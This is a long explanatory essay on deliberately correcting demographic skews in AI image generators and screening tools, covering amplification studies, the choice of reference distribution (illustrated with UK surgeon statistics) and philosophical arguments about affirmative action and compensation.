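# Correcting for historical injustice in AI outputs, and the dispute over the baseline

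## What a corrective skew is and why it needs a reference point

A corrective skew is a deliberate departure from the patterns in an AI system's data, which developers build into its outputs to counteract past injustice. AI systems learn from records such as captioned photographs, web pages and the files of past job applicants. If employers long kept women out of engineering, photographs of engineers show mostly men, and a system that learns from those photographs will tend to show mostly men too, even if nobody intends it. A developer who dislikes this result can change the system, but then has to decide how far to go.

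In an early example from image search, Suresh and Guttag (2019) asked in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* whether results for "CEO" should match the actual share of women in the job, which was 5% at Fortune 500 companies in 2018. Google had recently changed its results to show more women. That change may look like a modest correction, while many people thought the images from Google's Gemini in 2024 went much too far. Both judgments depend on what proportion the images should have had.

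Three kinds of system come up in these disputes. A screening tool learns from past cases to score applications, and a cut-off or ranking then turns each score into a decision. The common type of image generator, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image that fits the user's text remains. A language model repeatedly estimates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far, and picks one. Chance plays a part in generating both images and text, so a single picture of a male engineer is not evidence of a skew, which can be detected only by counting over many outputs.

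### One hundred images of an engineer

A request to an image generator for a photo of an engineer is an underspecified prompt, meaning that it leaves open the sex, race and age of the person in the picture. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, counted the women in images generated from such prompts by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two early open image generators. They compared the results with LAION, the public collection of captioned web images used to train the models. Women appeared in about 25% of the training images of engineers and about 10% of the generated ones. The models are several generations old and the figures are out of date, but the example still makes the necessary terms easy to define.

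The data distribution is how often each group appears, and in what roles, in the data a system learned from (here, 25 women in 100). The output distribution is how often each group appears, or how often a system selects its members, across many outputs (here, 10 women in 100). Anyone with the images can check both numbers. The reference distribution, or baseline, is the one against which somebody judges whether the outputs are skewed, and it can't be found by counting images. Measured against the training data, the outputs are 15 women short per 100. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses for comparison labour statistics in which women made up 16% of US engineers in 2023. Against that figure the outputs are 6 short, and against an even split they are 40 short. The target distribution is the one that a developer or user has declared the outputs should have. It may differ from the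 reference, since a developer could judge the outputs against an even split and still choose 40 women in 100 as the target.

Suppose the developer now raises the number of women from 10 to 40. The increase from 10 to 25 removes an exaggeration that the model introduced and brings the outputs back into line with the data. The increase from 25 to 40 departs from the data on purpose, and only this part is a corrective skew in the strict sense. The first increase requires no view of history, since someone who thought the make-up of the engineering profession was perfectly just could still object to a generator that exaggerates its imbalance. The second requires an argument that the pattern in the data should not carry forward, plus a reason for stopping at 40. An overcorrection is a corrective skew that overshoots its target or appears where it should not apply, so without a declared target,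 nobody can show that 55 women would be too many.

But the figure of 25 is less reliable than it looks. Seshadri and colleagues traced much of the gap between data and outputs to a mismatch between training captions and test prompts. People who write captions tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. An explicit gender word appeared in the captions of 68% of the training images of female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics. Prompts in bias tests deliberately omit such words. Women appeared in 40% of the engineer images whose captions mentioned gender, but in only 10% of those whose captions did not, the same share as in the outputs. So when the outputs are compared with training images captioned like the prompts, the model did not amplify the gender imbalance among engineers.

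The same held, less completely, across the 62 occupations they tested, with four prompts and 500 images per prompt and occupation. Their measure of amplification was

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For the engineer, that gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points when they took any caption that named the occupation. It fell to 8.66 once they dropped captions with gender words, and to 4.35 once they also picked the captions closest in wording to the prompts. When they fed the training captions themselves to the model as prompts, amplification nearly vanished, at 0.68 points. That last figure flatters the model somewhat, because a caption that states the person's gender more or less dictates the picture. On captions without gender words the remainder was 2.05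 points, small but still distinguishable from zero.

So even the strict definition depends on which images count as the data distribution. Corrective skew begins above 25 women if all the engineer images count, but above 10 if only those with captions resembling the prompt do. In the second case, every woman the developer adds is a deliberate departure from the distribution.

Later generators have not converged on any of these numbers. Gupta and Brown made 100 images per occupation with each of four Stable Diffusion models, from version 1.5 to version 3 Medium, and 96–97% of the engineers from each model were male. (With 100 images, the margin of error is up to about ten points either way, so a difference of a few women means little.) Across all 20 occupations, the male share rose from 77% in version 1.5 to 81% in the later SDXL, then fell to 70% in version 3 Medium. Commercial systems skew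 in different directions. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, collected 3,200 images from prompts such as "a person" and "someone". An automatic classifier labelled 93.7% of the people from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as women, and 29.4% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. More than 95% of the faces from each system were white. Wording also had a large effect, with GPT Image 1.5 producing 0.8% women for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone".

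Balestri treated both systems as black boxes and rightly drew no conclusion about what their developers intended. A corrective skew consists of an intention and a departure from a data distribution, and outsiders can usually observe neither in a closed commercial model. They can count that 93.7% of the people are women, but they cannot tell from the count whether anyone intended that.

### Where a skew comes from

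One reason an output distribution can look wrong is that the data accurately record an injustice. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call this historical bias and stress that it arises even when measurement and sampling are perfect. Their example is word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent the meanings of words. Embeddings learned from ordinary text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, and those learned from a particular decade's text reflect that decade's prejudices.

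Unrepresentative sampling is another source. ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, was meant to represent natural images in general, yet about 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Software trained on it did worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs from Pakistan or India. Sampling can also err in an unexpected direction. Women make up 25% of the engineers pictured in LAION, compared with 16% of engineers in the US workforce. The two figures cover different populations, since captioned images on the English-language web come from many countries and years, but if the US workforce is the baseline, the training data already over-represent women among engineers.

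Then there is amplification by the model itself. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, located one cause in guidance, the setting that controls how closely a diffusion model follows the prompt. In idealised form, guidance makes the model draw images with a probability proportional to

p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w,

where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the model simply follows the distribution it has learned. Raising w favours images that fit the prompt especially well, and if pictures of men fit "engineer" slightly better in the model's estimate, the advantage compounds. Take an invented advantage of 1.2 to 1 and a starting share of 25% women. At w = 7 the odds in favour of men have grown by a factor of 1.2⁶, or about 3, and the share of women has dropped to 10%. Kim and colleagues compared low and high settings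 on real models. With FLUX.2, a recent open generator, stronger guidance exaggerated the real-world majority in 96.2% of their test cases for mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% for mostly female ones. In related experiments Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, left the trained model untouched and changed only the settings for drawing images from it, and this alone could either raise or lower the skew.

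It matters which source is responsible because each has a different remedy. Suresh and Guttag describe a medical researcher whose software misses heart attacks in women. She adds more records of female patients and the software improves. Her colleague's software underrates women who apply for jobs as lab technicians. He also adds more women to his data, but the software does not improve because it learns from human ratings, and the added ratings have the same bias. Better sampling can correct a sampling fault, and better settings can reduce amplification, but neither will remove an injustice that the data reflect accurately. Developers use a corrective skew in that last case, but they cannot tell whether they are facing it from a count of 10 women in 100 alone.

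### Biased by which standard?

Much of the quarrel over corrected outputs comes from the word "bias". In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) proposed using it in an older, neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of another kind, and something can deviate from one standard while meeting another. They cite aerospace engineering, where 7.8% of the workforce were women, and speech and language pathology, where 97% were. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. (Women were 47.1% of employed people in the US in 2025, according to the official average used as a baseline in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a paper on a dataset of generated images.) Whether either profession is also morally biased depends on a moral standard and on further facts, such as a history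 of discrimination against women that has no counterpart for men.

Corrective skew fits this scheme. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that helps allocate health care and so shapes the future population. Its developers might train it on data showing the distribution they think ought to exist, accepting a statistical bias so that the system is unbiased by a moral standard. Sometimes every option is biased by some standard. If the law forbids using a statistically informative characteristic, a system must either use it and deviate from the legal standard or ignore it and deviate from the statistical one. Danks and London conclude that merely calling an algorithm biased is uninformative, because it leaves out the standard, the size of the deviation and whether the deviation is objectionable.

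In *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, Edenberg and Wood (2023) grant that separating the meanings of "bias" helps, but warn that a neutral definition can blunt public calls for justice and let companies avoid answering for harm. This is a fair warning about how people may use the definition, since a company can reply "biased by which standard?" and then do nothing. Yet leaving "bias" vague hardly serves critics better. A developer can dismiss a complaint that its depictions of engineers look biased more easily than a complaint that they show 10 women where its training set has 25.

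Researchers are often no more explicit about their baselines than companies. The formula Seshadri and colleagues used to define bias has a baseline of 50, which they state openly, but others leave theirs unstated. Roos and colleagues point out that studies sometimes speak of "amplification" after comparing outputs with real-world statistics, a comparison that cannot show whether a model exaggerated its training data or merely copied them. In their survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reserve "bias" for the measured disparity and "fairness" for the ideal. They find that authors mostly do not defend the ideal they choose, whether it is equal shares or a match with the workforce.

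### Allocation and depiction

The stakes of choosing a standard depend on what the outputs do. An allocative decision gives a scarce good, such as a job interview, to one person rather than another. If an employer has ten interview slots and a corrected screening tool lifts a woman from eleventh place to tenth, the man who held tenth place loses his interview. He is an identifiable person with a specific complaint, as she was before the correction. By contrast, when an image generator shows one more female engineer, no identifiable person loses anything.

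Representational harm is the harm a system does by how it depicts a group or by leaving it out. It is distinct from harm in allocation, where members of the group fail to get a good such as a loan. Edenberg and Wood, who take the distinction from the AI scholar Kate Crawford, explain that technical work has concentrated on allocation because a refused loan is a discrete event that one can count, while the effect of many stereotyped pictures is slow and diffuse. But Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed what people believed about the real make-up of groups, and such beliefs can influence hiring decisions.

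The two settings also differ in what can serve as a baseline. An employer can at least try to identify the qualified pool, the people who meet the job's requirements and could be selected. A request for "an engineer" has no such pool because it does not specify a country or decade. The same language model can write a story about an engineer and rank engineers' job applications, and a share of women that harms nobody in the story may keep a real applicant from getting an interview.

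## Deciding whether to correct at all

Philosophers worked out most of the arguments about correcting past injustice while debating jobs and university places in the United States, long before software ranked job applicants or generated pictures of engineers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, the literature took off in 1973, when a new journal published essays by Thomas Nagel and Judith Jarvis Thomson. The dispute at the time was over the hiring "goals" and "timetables" that federal rules imposed on government contractors. Several of the arguments depend on jobs being scarce. Others apply equally well to a picture of an engineer, which nobody competes for.

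### Is leaving the data alone neutral?

A developer who reproduces the patterns in the data may seem to take no side, so anyone who wants to depart from them has to justify doing so. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked a similar presumption in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours. Sunstein thought the judges' mistake concerned the baseline, whereas most critics of the decision had accused them of overreaching. The judges treated the existing distribution of wealth and bargaining power as natural, so they saw a limit on hours as the government taking sides and the absence of a limit as neutral. But the law had helped produce that distribution through court decisions about what counted as property and which contracts to enforce, so leaving the distribution in place was also a choice.

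The argument applies easily to AI. If the pattern in the data results partly from earlier decisions, such as employers' refusal to hire women as engineers, and the developer could alter it in the outputs, releasing the system unaltered is a decision the developer has to defend. An image generator has no untouched state anyway, because somebody chose which photographs to collect, and the guidance setting alone can change the share of women in the pictures.

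Still, this only removes the presumption in favor of keeping to the data. A developer may have a good reason to keep to it, for instance that users want to see the world as it is. And anyone who departs from the data still needs a reason for the direction they choose and for how far they go.

### Compensation, and who pays for it

In "Preferential Hiring" (1973), Thomson defended giving preference to women and Black candidates for university posts when the competing candidates were equally qualified. She argued that the community had wronged these groups by shutting them out and owed them amends, and that jobs were a fitting form of amends because they were among the things it had denied them. She compared the policy with the preference for veterans in the civil service, where few people object if a veteran wins a tie. Bernard Boxill had argued in "The Morality of Reparation" (1972) that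 a benefit counts as reparation only if the wrongdoer also acknowledges that it is due because of past wrongdoing.

The obvious objection is that the man who loses the interview may never have wronged anyone. Thomson replied that he has probably still profited from the exclusion of others. But so have the older men who already hold the good jobs, and they give up nothing. George Sher gave a better answer in "Justifying Reverse Discrimination in Employment" (1975). If discrimination has left a candidate less able to compete, through worse schooling for example, her rival would win partly because of it. Preference removes that advantage, and the burden falls on him rather than on other men because he would otherwise gain from the wrong in this competition. However, Sher's argument covers only candidates whose ability to compete has actually suffered. It cannot justify preferring every member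 of a group, which is what a screening tool does if its only information about an applicant's history is her sex.

In *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination*, Nagel (1973) conceded that justice does not require preferential policies but argued that they are not seriously unjust, because the system they depart from is already unjust. On this view, the disappointed applicant loses something he had no very strong claim to, so an employer may correct a hiring tool but is not obliged to.

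Another objection is that the benefits go to the wrong people. The women who reach a shortlist for an engineering job have often suffered less from exclusion than women whose schools steered them away from mathematics and who never applied. Boxill replied that somebody who has lost one leg may deserve less compensation than somebody who has lost two, but still deserves some. This answers the charge that the beneficiaries deserve nothing, but it doesn't show that a corrected shortlist is a good way to compensate for exclusion. The critics seem to be right on that point, because adjusting a ranking can't help people who are not in it.

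### Integration and stigma

Elizabeth Anderson, in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), made a case for correction that doesn't depend on a debt for past injustice. She argued that segregation helps cause inequality today. It cuts people off from the acquaintances through whom others hear about jobs, and it lets stereotypes survive because few people meet anyone who contradicts them. If she is right, an employer who integrates the workforce removes a continuing cause of harm. The woman who gets the job is helping to integrate the workplace rather than receiving compensation, so it matters much less whether she suffered more than the women who never applied.

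This defence fails if the new employees remain isolated, or if colleagues assume that they owe their jobs to a preference. An essay in The New York Review of Books described the more general worry that any racial distinction encourages prejudice, even one meant to benefit minorities, but treated this as a disputed empirical question that it was far too early to decide. Supporters of preferences can add that women in male professions faced doubts about their competence before anyone gave them preference, so the fair comparison is between the stigma with the policy and the stigma without it. A moral version of the objection holds that racial distinctions are unjust in themselves, even if they reduce prejudice in the long run. Evidence about stigma can't answer this version, which requires an argument like Nagel's that departing from an unjust system does nobody a serious wrong.

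### Closing a gap without asking who made it

The compensation argument begins with a past wrong, and the integration argument with a continuing separation. Many technical methods for making software fairer don't begin with a cause, and Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) criticise them for this in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. Such a method starts from an idea of a fair world, for example one in which a system selects men and women at equal rates. It then measures how far the real outputs are from that parity and adjusts the software until the gap closes. Philosophers call this ideal theory, because it involves describing a just society first and judging the actual one by how far it falls short. Fazelpour and Lipton draw on Anderson and prefer non-ideal theory, in which one starts from an actual complaint, looks for the mechanism that produced it, and asks who is responsible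 for changing that mechanism.

They illustrate the difference with student numbers at US universities, where there is one gap between white and East Asian students and another between Black and white students. East Asian students are well represented despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are under-represented because of such a history. A parity measure flags both gaps as violations because it depends only on their size.

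A remedy that ignores the causes of a disparity can also harm some of the people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe software that had to admit men and women to a computer science graduate programme at equal rates without considering their sex. It reached parity by favouring applicants in subfields that women had historically chosen more often, such as human–computer interaction. Women in heavily male subfields such as machine learning, where the need for diversity was greatest, were at a disadvantage because their applications resembled men's.

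Ideal theory can mislead opponents of correction as well. Anderson denies that institutions should ignore race now just because a perfectly just society would. The political theorist Robert Taylor has argued that John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity rules out racial preferences as a way to overcome the legacy of oppression. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Affirmative Action* point out that Rawls meant his principles for a "well-ordered" society, and a principle for a society without that legacy may be a poor guide for one that has it.

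If unequal schooling leads to unequal hiring, it is unclear how much of the difference an employer should make up for. Fazelpour and Lipton offer no formula and think the answer takes human judgement about the particular case. At least part of the answer is easy for the hundred pictures of engineers. If a developer's own settings have pushed the share of women below their share in the training images, the developer caused that gap and should close it. A duty to counteract the shortage of women in the profession, which the developer did not cause, would need some further basis, such as the harm of passing the pattern on.

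Their standard requires knowing how an injustice arose and what a proposed remedy would do to the wider society, and developers rarely know either. But developers' systems are already in use, so waiting for a full causal account means keeping the existing pattern, which by Sunstein's reasoning also needs a defence.

Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang (2021) share the complaint about idealism but draw a more radical conclusion. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, they argue that standard fairness methods leave inequality in place because they try to make software neutral among deeply unequal groups. They propose that designers openly aim to undo that inequality, with attention to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once, such as Black women. Their proposal covers harms of depiction as well as allocation, and it includes abandoning a system when no adjustment would make it acceptable.

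To count as reparation in Boxill's sense, a correction would have to be public and come from someone who accepts responsibility for the wrong. A company that sells screening software usually did not exclude anybody, but the employer who buys it may have, and the two could disagree about which of them owes the reparation. An unannounced correction does not meet Boxill's condition, because it involves no acknowledgement of the wrong. It might still do some good, but its defenders would have to justify it by its effects.

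### Do pictures change what people believe?

The last argument for correction is entirely about effects. If pictures of engineers show mostly men, viewers may come to think of engineering as men's work. Fewer women then apply, or employers take them less seriously, and the next collection of photographs again shows mostly men. A developer who corrects the pictures would weaken this loop at one point. Each step is an empirical claim, and researchers have mostly tested the step from pictures to beliefs.

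Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked people in the US what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people image search results in which they had manipulated the share of women, and immediately repeated the question. In percentage points, the second answer came out as

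second estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the images.

The paper summarizes this as an average shift of about 7%, meaning that the images had a 7% weight in the final answer. Raising the number of women in the images from 10 to 50 in 100 would therefore raise the second estimate by 0.07 × 40, or 2.8 points, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 5 points. The two-week wait came before the images were shown, so the experiment measured an effect within minutes of seeing them.

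Larger changes in what people saw have also produced small changes in what they thought. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) split 423 Americans into three groups. People in one group each looked up 22 occupations on Google Images, those in another searched Google News for written descriptions of occupations, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The pictures people found were more strongly gendered than the texts by 0.42 on average, while the image group's ratings were more strongly gendered than either other group's by 0.06. That would be three percentage points if the scale measured the share of men and women, but participants were rating an association. The difference was larger for some occupations, such as "model", which scored −0.32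 after text and −0.62 after images.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, come closest to testing a correction, because they compared stereotyped pictures with deliberately varied ones. In each of four experiments, participants saw six AI-generated faces and then estimated a percentage: the share of people in a profession who are white, the share who are men, the share of Middle Eastern men who have beards, or the share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads. Compared with the 135 people per question who saw no pictures, those who saw the varied faces gave lower estimates on all four questions, and those who saw the stereotyped faces gave higher estimates on every question except the one about white people. Attributing the pictures to AI rather than to an artist made no significant difference, so there is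 little reason to expect that labeling a skewed picture "AI-generated" would stop it from influencing viewers.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but they compared them with estimates from people who had seen no pictures, not with the true percentages. In the varied set for the first question, only one of the six chefs, dietitians or journalists was white, well below the real share in the US. Pictures like these could push an estimate below the true percentage as easily as towards it.

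*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a similar effect from a more realistic exposure. One hundred people repeatedly chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion. The pictures appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds, about as long as people look at an image while scrolling on a phone. White men made up 85% of the pictures, although men of all races hold only 44.3% of such jobs in the US. After seeing the pictures, participants picked the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the rate fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%.

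All of these measurements came soon after participants saw the pictures. The only sign of a longer effect comes from Guilbeault and colleagues, who also gave participants an implicit association test, which infers bias from how fast people sort words into categories. Three days later, the image group still showed a stronger bias than the controls. However, psychologists dispute how reliable this test is, and the researchers call their implicit results merely suggestive. Even immediately after the searches, the image and text groups did not differ significantly on the test. Kay and colleagues point to research on television, according to which years of viewing shape people's picture of the world. None of these experiments shows whether small effects from images add up in the same way, fade within an hour, or disappear among everything else that people know about engineers.

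There is less evidence for the later links in the loop. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) report in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that searching for images of occupations shifted 459 participants' beliefs about age and gender, and also their hiring preferences. These were preferences stated in a survey, not decisions about real applicants. On what flows back into the data, *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments with 2,994 US adults, in which people made fewer biased choices of content when less of what AI offered them was stereotyped. No study has traced the whole loop from a corrected picture to a changed workforce.

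Corrections may work less well than stereotypes. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose words to describe strangers' characters from photographs, with advice presented as coming from an AI. Advice that contradicted gender stereotypes cancelled and even reversed participants' initial bias, but they more readily followed advice that confirmed the stereotypes. This was written advice about individuals, so the result may not hold for pictures.

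### What carries over from jobs to pictures

The compensation argument for preferential hiring applies poorly to AI outputs. A picture of a woman engineer gives nothing to the women whom engineering firms turned away, and it takes nothing from any applicant. The most serious objection to preferential hiring, that it burdens innocent men, therefore disappears. Most of the worry about stigma disappears too, since an invented engineer has no colleagues to doubt her. The integration argument applies little better than the compensation argument, because integration works through actual contact between people. The remaining arguments for correction are Sunstein's point that the default is itself a choice, and the feedback loop.

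The objection from truth, on the other hand, matters more for pictures than for hiring. In hiring there is a fairly good reply to it, since a score that departs from the data may be more accurate if the data are ratings by people who underrated women. That reply doesn't work for pictures, because they don't estimate a hidden quality like ability that the data could have mismeasured. If 16% of US engineers are women but half of the pictured ones are, a viewer who takes the pictures as evidence of the real share will be wrong.

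How far correction misleads viewers depends on how much the outputs change their beliefs, and the loop argument depends on the same effect. By Kay and colleagues' estimate, showing 50 women in 100 instead of 16 would raise a viewer's guess at the share of women by about 2.4 points. If that is too small to mislead people, it is hard to claim that it will change who becomes an engineer. Small effects may accumulate, but then the error would accumulate too. Supporters of correction can fairly answer that a skew towards men also misleads viewers, and that slightly overestimating the share of women in engineering does less damage than slightly underestimating it. They should then acknowledge that they are defending an inaccuracy because they think it is useful.

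Whether to correct also depends heavily on the request. Someone who wants a picture of an engineer for a birthday card is not asking how many engineers are women, so no picture could give a false answer. Someone who wants to see the staff of a particular firm in 1950 is asking about a fact, so the case for correcting the picture is very weak. Most requests for "an engineer" fall between these two, and the user may not have thought about which kind of picture they want.

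The remaining objection is that a company with a popular image generator decides what millions of people see when they ask for a picture of an engineer, without a vote and often without telling anyone. An employer's preferences, by contrast, affect the people who apply to that employer, and the law already limits those preferences. The company can also choose the measure it uses to declare itself fair. Fazelpour and Lipton cite the hiring platform Pymetrics, which advertised a system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on one parity measure.

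One possible reply is to let users decide. AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of Stable Diffusion in which users set the shares of each sex and race. But many people will never change such a setting, so they will see whatever the company chose as the default. Leaving the data uncorrected would also be the company's decision. The company can, however, publish what it has chosen and why, so that outsiders have something specific to dispute.

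## Choosing the reference distribution

A company that publishes a target for its pictures of surgeons will have to explain why it chose 40% women rather than 17% or 50%. At least eight distributions could reasonably serve as the standard: the training data, the people now in the role, the people qualified for it, the national population, the world population, equal shares, the distribution that would exist without past injustice, and any distribution the user specifies.

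### Thirty-five women among a hundred surgeons

Suppose that 100 requests to an image generator for a photo of a British surgeon produce 35 women. British figures are unusually good for judging this number because they cover doctors from medical school to senior posts. In February 2025, women were 16.9% of doctors in surgery and 50.04% of all licensed doctors, according to *More female than male doctors for first time ever in the UK* from the General Medical Council (GMC), the regulator that licenses doctors. Women made up 60% of new medical students in 2023/24.

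Two reports from the Royal College of Surgeons of England cover the stages in between. *Widening gender gap threatens hard-won gains for women in surgery* (2025) gives a ratio of 1.95 applications from men to each one from women for surgical training posts in 2024, so women submitted 33.9% of applications. They received 40% of the posts. *Just 6% of surgeons working in private healthcare are women* (2026) reports that women were only 6.2% of surgeons at the five largest private hospital groups. The Office for National Statistics' *Population estimates for the UK, England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland* (2026) gives 35.4 million females and 34.0 million males in the UK in mid-2025, so 51.0% of the population was female.

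If G is the percentage of women in the images and R the percentage in the reference distribution, the apparent bias is G − R. With G fixed at 35, this is 35 − R percentage points, so it depends only on the choice of reference distribution.

| Reference | Women per 100 (R) | Apparent bias (35 − R) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons at the largest private hospital groups | 6.2 | +28.8 |
| Doctors in surgery | 16.9 | +18.1 |
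| Applications for surgical training | 33.9 | +1.1 |
| Surgical training posts | 40 | −5 |
| All licensed doctors | 50.0 | −15.0 |
| World population | about 50 | about −15 |
| Equal shares | 50 | −15 |
| UK population | 51.0 | −16.0 |
| New medical students | 60 | −25 |

The margin of error is about nine points either way, so this sample shows no clear bias relative to applications or training posts, but it does relative to every other baseline in the table. One critic could fairly complain that the generator shows twice as many women surgeons as there really are, and another that it leaves out 30% of the women it should show.

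### Copying the data or the profession

Researchers who test for amplification, such as Seshadri and colleagues, use the training data as the reference. The table has no row for the training data because that would require counting the surgeons in a particular model's training images. The training data are also a weak standard for what outputs ought to be, because nobody decided what share of the surgeons on the web should be women. That share depends on such things as which hospitals put staff photographs online and which of those pages a collector happened to copy.

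A more popular choice is the people who do the job now. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) compared pictures of workers from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 with an official US household survey and found that all three exaggerated real disparities of sex and race. Smith and colleagues cite an audit by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce statistics. Generators can also show too few white men, as DALL-E 3 did in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, which used practising critical care doctors as the reference.

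This reference suits a viewer who wants to know what the profession looks like today, provided that people agree on who belongs to it, which they may not. In the Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh's *Achieving Gender Parity in Licensed Doctors* (2025), the college's president put women at "only a third" of UK surgeons, about twice the GMC's figure. Whether trainees count as surgeons could explain much of the difference. By the Edinburgh figure, 35 women in 100 is almost exactly right. The share also varies by specialty. In RCS England's *Statistics*, women make up 8.8% of consultants, the most senior grade, in trauma and orthopaedics and 28.9% in paediatric surgery, the lowest and highest shares of any specialty.

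The other weakness of the workforce as a standard is that it partly reflects who could become a surgeon decades ago. Women were 3% of consultant surgeons in 1991 and nearly 17% in 2024, and some of the men who trained in the earlier period are still working. *Bias in Generative AI* deals with this by treating the workforce as a minimum that generators should at least match, with a more equal distribution as the aspiration. That minimum is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much more equal the outputs should be.

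Anyone selecting people has reason to use the qualified pool as the baseline, since an employer can't hire from outside it. This choice assumes that the requirements are sound and that what happened to people before they applied is someone else's responsibility. Training in trauma and orthopaedics, which deals with bones and joints, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. According to RCS England, roughly five men applied for every woman in both 2021 and 2024, so women were about 17% of applicants. Their share of the places fell from 29% to 17%. Compared with the pool, women received far more than their proportional share of places in 2021 and a proportional share in 2024, so an employer using this baseline has nothing to correct. RCS England cites the same fall, also correctly, as evidence that the specialty is becoming more male-dominated.

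The pool has no obvious boundary either. For surgical training, it could be applicants, all licensed doctors, or recent medical students, and the share of women ranges from about 34% to 60% depending on the choice. An employer who counts only applicants will find the least to correct. The 34% is also uncertain, because it counts applications rather than people, and RCS England suspects that men send more applications each.

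### Populations and equal shares

Using the national population as the reference for surgeons assumes either that every group would supply surgeons in proportion to its size if nothing unfair stood in the way, or that pictures should represent the public whatever the profession looks like. The population includes children and pensioners, which hardly matters for sex but would give absurd results for the age of surgeons. With race, this reference can reverse the direction of a correction. The GMC reports that doctors from ethnic minorities now outnumber white doctors in the UK, although most people in the country are white. A developer who matched pictures of doctors to the population would therefore show a smaller share of minority doctors than the profession has.

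A generator with users in many countries has no single national population to match, so some researchers use the world population as the baseline. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested eight Western and Chinese image models on neutral faces and compared the results with global estimates, which are close to parity between the sexes and about 11% white. Only Kolors and Wan2.1 produced fairly even numbers of men and women, and more than 80–90% of the faces from Kolors, Proteus and SANA were white. The world population is a reasonable standard for a request such as "a person", which mentions no place, but a poor one for a request such as "a surgeon in Leeds".

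Giving each group an equal share requires no statistics. AlDahoul and colleagues did this in their experiment on the sex of professionals, where half of the varied pictures showed women. The choice assumes that each group deserves the same visibility regardless of its size. For sex, an even split differs from the UK population by one percentage point, so developers can adopt it without much argument about which country to use. But it would underrepresent women in pictures of British obstetricians and gynaecologists, 63% of whom are women.

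If the developer gives every racial group an equal share, the size of that share depends on how many categories there are. With white, Black, Asian and other, each group gets 25%. If the developer splits "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian, each group gets 20%, and the combined Asian share rises from 25% to 40% without any change in the population. Someone also has to decide which characteristics to equalise. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023), a paper on software that lets users compare such settings, describes a user who wanted pictures of children in science for a presentation. The equal-shares setting applied to age as well as sex and race, so one of the children became an older woman.

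Smith and colleagues sort the targets that researchers set for image models into three families. Demographic parity means equal shares for each group, and proportional representation means matching an outside statistic such as a census or workforce survey. Performance parity means that a generator works equally well for every group, for example by following a prompt for a Black woman as accurately as one for a white man. Performance parity doesn't involve a reference distribution, so a generator could show 10 or 50 women in every 100 surgeons and still pass, as long as its pictures of women were as good as its pictures of men. It is worth testing because it separates complaints about quality from complaints about numbers, but it doesn't determine how many women there should be.

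### Are the measured differences real?

People who choose between the profession and the population often disagree about why the two differ. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, made this disagreement precise for software that makes decisions about people. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's surgical skill, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as exam results or years of experience. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so any claim that a decision is fair needs an assumption about how the measurements relate to them.

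One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that measured differences are real. For every two applicants,

|true difference − measured difference| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that groups have almost the same distribution of the underlying quality. For every two groups,

W(group 1, group 2) < ε,

where W is the average amount by which one would have to shift the members of one group to make its distribution match the other's, using the most economical set of shifts. If this holds, a large gap between the groups' measurements comes from the measuring. Friedler and colleagues also allow a weaker reading, in which the groups really do differ by the time of the decision, but for reasons outside people's control, so the decision should treat them as equal. The mathematics is the same in both readings, though the weaker one is a moral claim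 that no measurement of skill could refute.

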